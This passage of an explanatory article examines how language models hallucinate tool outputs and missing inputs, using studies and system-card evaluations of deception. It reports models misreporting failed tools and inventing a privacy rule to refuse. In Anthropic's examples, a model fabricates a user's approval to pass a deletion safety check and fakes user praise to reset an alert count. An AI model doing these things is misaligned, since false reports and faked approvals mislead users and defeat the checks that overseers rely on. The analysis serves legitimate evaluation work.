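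Reasoning raised every rate in the table, but some increases are small. For Qwen3-8B without tools, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or from 12 to 16 responses out of 296.

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that involve tools, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. When the model had to reason before acting, its hallucination rate without tools rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. When it acted directly, the rate rose only to 41.4%. The team attributes the difference to reasoning, but the reasoning version also improved much more on the training task, from 0.22 to 0.45, while the direct version reached 0.28. Part of the difference may therefore come from how much each version learned about calling tools. Training the model on mathematics problems without tools also increased hallucination in both tests, which is better evidence that practice with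 tools isn't the only cause.

Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly in these tests, unlike the retrieval status line. The situations differ because a model without a tool has to detect that something is absent, with no failed payload to inspect. Further training on preferred and rejected answers reduced hallucination more but also made the model less useful.

### Broken tools and missing images in system cards

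AI companies test for the same fault before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a report called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classifies the fault as deception, which it defines as a response that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". OpenAI had found that earlier models made up information when a browsing tool was unreliable, or answered questions about an image that nobody had attached.

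To reduce this, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting so. In some, the tools were disabled or returned error codes. In others, an essential input was missing. OpenAI then compared the new model with its predecessor, o3, and reported the share of responses that it classified as deceptive:

| Test | GPT-5, reasoning version | o3 |
|---|---|---|
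| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 9% | 87% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't overcome | 17% | 47% |

As with the fictional bank balance, a model that describes a chart when the image is missing can't be relying on evidence. The improvement is large, but OpenAI had trained the model on the same kinds of situation, so the gain may be smaller for unfamiliar failures.

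The browsing result also complicates the finding that models honestly report failures that their tools signal. If the test's tools returned error codes, as in the training tasks, o3 often misreported failures that the tools had signalled. This is possibly because o3 could answer many web questions from memory and then imply that it had looked them up, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had no remembered balance to report. The two projects also used different definitions, so it is too early to conclude that error messages are enough to keep every model honest.

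OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviours using prompts meant to represent ordinary use. Such a test estimates how often users encounter these behaviours, while a test with broken tools estimates how likely they are once a tool has failed. The first rate can be very low even when the second is high, because most tools work most of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a direct test of what Anthropic calls "input hallucination". One set of 500 prompts asked for work that needed unavailable tools, such as running code or querying a database. Another 500 referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders. The web page *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises the test, gives a non-hallucination rate of 84.8%, so about 15% of the answers behind that figure invented a tool or an input.

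Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, defined input hallucination as inventing or materially misrepresenting "the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns". Anthropic scored it in about 4,100 simulated investigations, in which one model probed the model being tested and a judge rated the transcripts. The new model hallucinated inputs significantly less than its predecessors. The scores are useful only for comparing models, because they are averages that include many scenarios in which input hallucination was unlikely. Another limitation is that the judge was an earlier Claude model.

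A separate Anthropic classifier searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 11%, which comes entirely from tasks with broken tools.

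### When is "dishonest" the right word?

In ordinary use, a dishonest speaker believes one thing and conveys another in order to mislead. Sethi and colleagues assign their labels by comparing the answer with the payload and the tool's description, which does not test for belief or intent. They call both kinds of misreport dishonest because both misrepresent the world to the user. By that standard, every hallucination would be dishonest, including one that results from misreading a field.

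The success of the status line shows that the model could recognise the failures. But an instruction to report the status also prompts the model to check, so without it the model may have carelessly overlooked the failures rather than noticed them and left them out.

Stronger evidence against carelessness would come from the model's own output. Sethi and colleagues saw some answers that correctly declared FAILED and then gave a false reason for not answering. The model had already written the correct status, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation. If a model noted an empty payload in its reasoning and then gave a confident figure in its answer, that would be similar evidence. OpenAI's definition covers such a case because the answer misrepresents the model's reasoning.

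A false excuse is harder to classify when the model has been given a safety instruction. When Singh told the models to protect privacy and not to share restricted information, the share of answers that blamed a policy for the missing data rose from 0.25% to 3.95%, or from one answer to 15. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. Singh argues that no rule restricted those records and that the models invented one. But a model told to guard confidential information might have withheld a patient's allergies even if the tool had returned them, in which case privacy would be the real reason for the refusal. Singh tested only failed calls. Running the same questions with complete records would show how many of these refusals depended on the failure.

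A false statement that serves a purpose also deserves more suspicion than a random one. Anthropic describes an example of each from its internal use of Fable 5.1. In the first, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion that would free computing power for an experiment, and the model made up a quotation from the user to pass the check. In the second, the model was counting alerts that had gone without a human response. It claimed that a user, whose name it had also made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the count. The model invented an input in both cases, but only the quotation removed an obstacle to its task. The purpose of that quotation is still an inference from one transcript, and Anthropic reports such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

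Anthropic's audit sensibly scores input hallucination and intentional deception of users separately, although a judge still has to infer intent from the transcript. The company is less careful with its training classifier. The category is called "lying about its own work", but the classifier tests only whether the model's report contradicts its actions.

An invented balance misleads a customer equally whether or not the model recognised the failure. The developer fixing the problem needs to know which happened, because clearer error messages and a required status line can help a model that overlooks failures but may do little for one that recognises a failure and conceals it.
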